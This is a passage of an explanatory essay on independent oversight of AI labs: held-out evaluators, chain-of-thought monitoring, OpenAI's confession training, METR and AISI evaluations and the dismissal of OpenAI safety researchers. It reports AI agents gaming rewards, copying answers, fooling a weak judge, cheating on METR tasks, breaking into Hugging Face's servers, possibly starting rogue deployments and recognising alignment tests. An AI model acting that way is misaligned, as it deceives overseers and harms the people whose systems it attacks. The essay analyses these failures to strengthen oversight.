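A held-out evaluator is a set of test questions, or a second model acting as judge, whose scores never influence what the model being trained learns. Developers need one because a reward can be wrong without anyone noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching a result by methods it had not intended. During one training run, agents used such methods increasingly often. One agent copied an answer it should have worked out itself and received the reward for success.

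OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a deliberate version of this failure. Researchers trained a model against a weak judge that they knew it could fool, and used a stronger evaluator to check the results. The weak judge's scores showed the model becoming more accurate, while the stronger evaluator's showed it getting worse. The correct answers provided the same check in the mathematics training by Ackermann and colleagues. A second score helps only if someone looks at it and is willing to stop the run.

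The evaluator also stops being independent once it affects training. If developers add its score to the reward, the score becomes one more proxy for the model to exploit, like the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can also spoil a test less obviously, by using it to choose between models. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 80 per cent of questions right in the long run, and tests each on the same 500 questions. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high, so the winner will typically score a little over 83 per cent. The team will then report an improvement that does not exist, because the model would score about 80 per cent on new questions. (The effect is smaller if all the versions tend to fail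 on the same questions.) Developers therefore need one test for everyday choices and another that they use rarely, preferably held by people who gain nothing from a high score.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can also serve as held-out evidence. People can read it for signs of misconduct, but it becomes less reliable if training rewards reasoning that looks innocent. When the nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it praised the company for not training against the chain of thought, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions.

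METR had seen the model cheat on tasks and was somewhat reassured that it did so openly. A developer that notices and reports such faults would probably notice worse ones too. But METR could become more worried if later models seem much better behaved, because those models may have learned only to avoid what gets noticed. A clean record was weak evidence of safety even for the shuttle, which could not learn what its inspectors were looking for.

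A developer can weaken this evidence without training on it. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) noted that OpenAI itself had described its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". Safety researchers had warned that technical changes in the new model could make it harder to investigate incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Confessions

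OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge also tested something like a dissent channel. After the model answers, it is told to write a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction and constraint the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it broke a rule.

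In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those numbers, but some of the labels were wrong. In its confession, it marked this requirement as not met.

Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. They explain that the comparison is limited because a model that misbehaves and then confesses is rewarded for both. Few employers would offer those terms, but they address the fear of retaliation that weakens human dissent channels such as the NRC's.

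OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to confess, and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then did not confess was 4.4 per cent. This is encouraging, but as OpenAI defines it, the figure appears to be a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. On that reading, the model failed to confess to about 9 per cent of its violations if it misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

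The researchers used the same weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. Surprisingly, as the answers got worse, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model was confessing to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a truthful account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge. That is plausible, but it may become less true as models get better at inventing stories. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, which used relatively little computing and data, and does not yet know whether the honesty will survive larger-scale training.

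It was unclear how often dissents under the NRC's procedures changed decisions. A model's confession, by design, does not affect the reward for the answer it describes, so training can keep reinforcing a bad habit while the model reports it more and more faithfully. To stop this, developers have to read the confessions and fix the tests that rewarded the bad answers. Deducting reward whenever the model confessed would instead teach it to stop confessing.

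Confessions are also limited by the model's understanding. Roger Boisjoly read the evidence differently from the people who had accepted a risk, so he objected to it. When a model reports on itself, nobody else interprets the evidence. Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. This resembles normalization of deviance. Having the model list its original instructions first is a sensible precaution, for the same reason that human reviewers should start from the original requirement.

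### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators can supply that second reading if the company gives them access. In May 2024 *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in early 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Access has improved a great deal since that report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published model evaluations up to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models and were done without the developers' involvement.

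For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a version without its guardrails, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the tasks on which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
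|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well be right, but METR relied on OpenAI's own evidence where the independent evidence was weakest.

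OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed the evaluation's conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR had more freedom in a broader exercise earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR examined each company as a whole instead of one model just before its release. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report*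 (2026) adds that one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

None of the four companies could veto the public report, but they could redact their own information, and METR had offered each of them the option of leaving silently partway through. METR was unusually frank about how needing the companies' cooperation affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its findings. Each of those choices is reasonable, but a board with a legal right to information would have to make fewer of them.

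METR can still be blunt. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people using its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so the need for access is more likely to put pressure on it than the need for money.

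The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed how much an evaluator's findings depend on its mandate. According to METR's account, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 messages from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, posted over several weeks on a public website. Even a perfect study of METR's week could have missed much of this activity, just as the Baker Panel's mandate kept it from examining BP's drilling.

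### Can an outside evaluator stop a release?

METR cannot. Apollo Research (2026), another outside evaluator, describes access to models before release as something that several developers have granted voluntarily.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, but its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI risks. It was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years or so. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. This probably prevents some harm, though the companies still decide whether to release them.

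AISI also publishes results that a developer might not welcome. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's finding that this OpenAI model was the second to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. A finding after release can still lead to a repair or a restriction, but by then customers are relying on the product, and withdrawing it is much more disruptive than delaying it would have been.

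Governments have more power over releases than evaluators do. The trade publication Forkast reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June 2026, under a voluntary framework for safety testing, and that the model became public on 9 July. A government that relies on such tests is also limited by their weaknesses. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16 per cent of samples that it might be undergoing an alignment test, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests, or only that it mentioned them less often, whereas workplace inspectors know that an employer can notice an inspection.

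### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain a company's systems and suggest what to ask for. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that the rules for those conversations can be unclear. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company had dismissed three staff after an internal investigation, and that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation. The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

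A week later OpenAI confirmed the dismissals. It said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company describing a "significant breach of trust".

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR but gave no further detail, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety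 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI's public statement was not specific enough for outsiders to judge who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while doing the work their employer assigned. Companies need such rules, and METR itself thinks it reasonable for developers to check its reports for trade secrets.

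The damage to outside review is much the same whoever is right. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. An employee who meets METR next month may well decide it is safest to answer only the question asked. OpenAI could reduce that fear by agreeing with its evaluators in advance on what staff may discuss, and by naming someone who can settle doubtful cases within a day or so. Telling staff what kind of disclosure led to the dismissals, as far as confidentiality allows, would also help.

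### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed making this kind of contact routine. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to giving this access whether or not its competitors did.

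In November, Amodei (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The other four were risk assessments, testing and auditing, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to slow the most advanced development. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

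The proposal would help mainly by bringing in new information. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator working on site could ask to see what a report had left out. By watching training, they could also notice a team resetting a reference policy, starting to choose models with a held-out test, or beginning to penalise confessions, all of which a test of the finished model might miss.

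Access does not give embedded evaluators the power to refuse. Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, but those supervisors represent an authority with legal powers over the bank. A nonprofit has only the rights in its agreement with the company. In June Amodei had called for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of the most advanced models. Embedded evaluators would be considerably stronger if they could report to such a regulator.

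Outside reviewers would also need protection from becoming part of the team. AI companies could replace them every year, as Vaughan suggested for NASA's outside observers. METR considered its working relationships when deciding which redactions to dispute, even though most of its staff did not share an office with the companies they were assessing.
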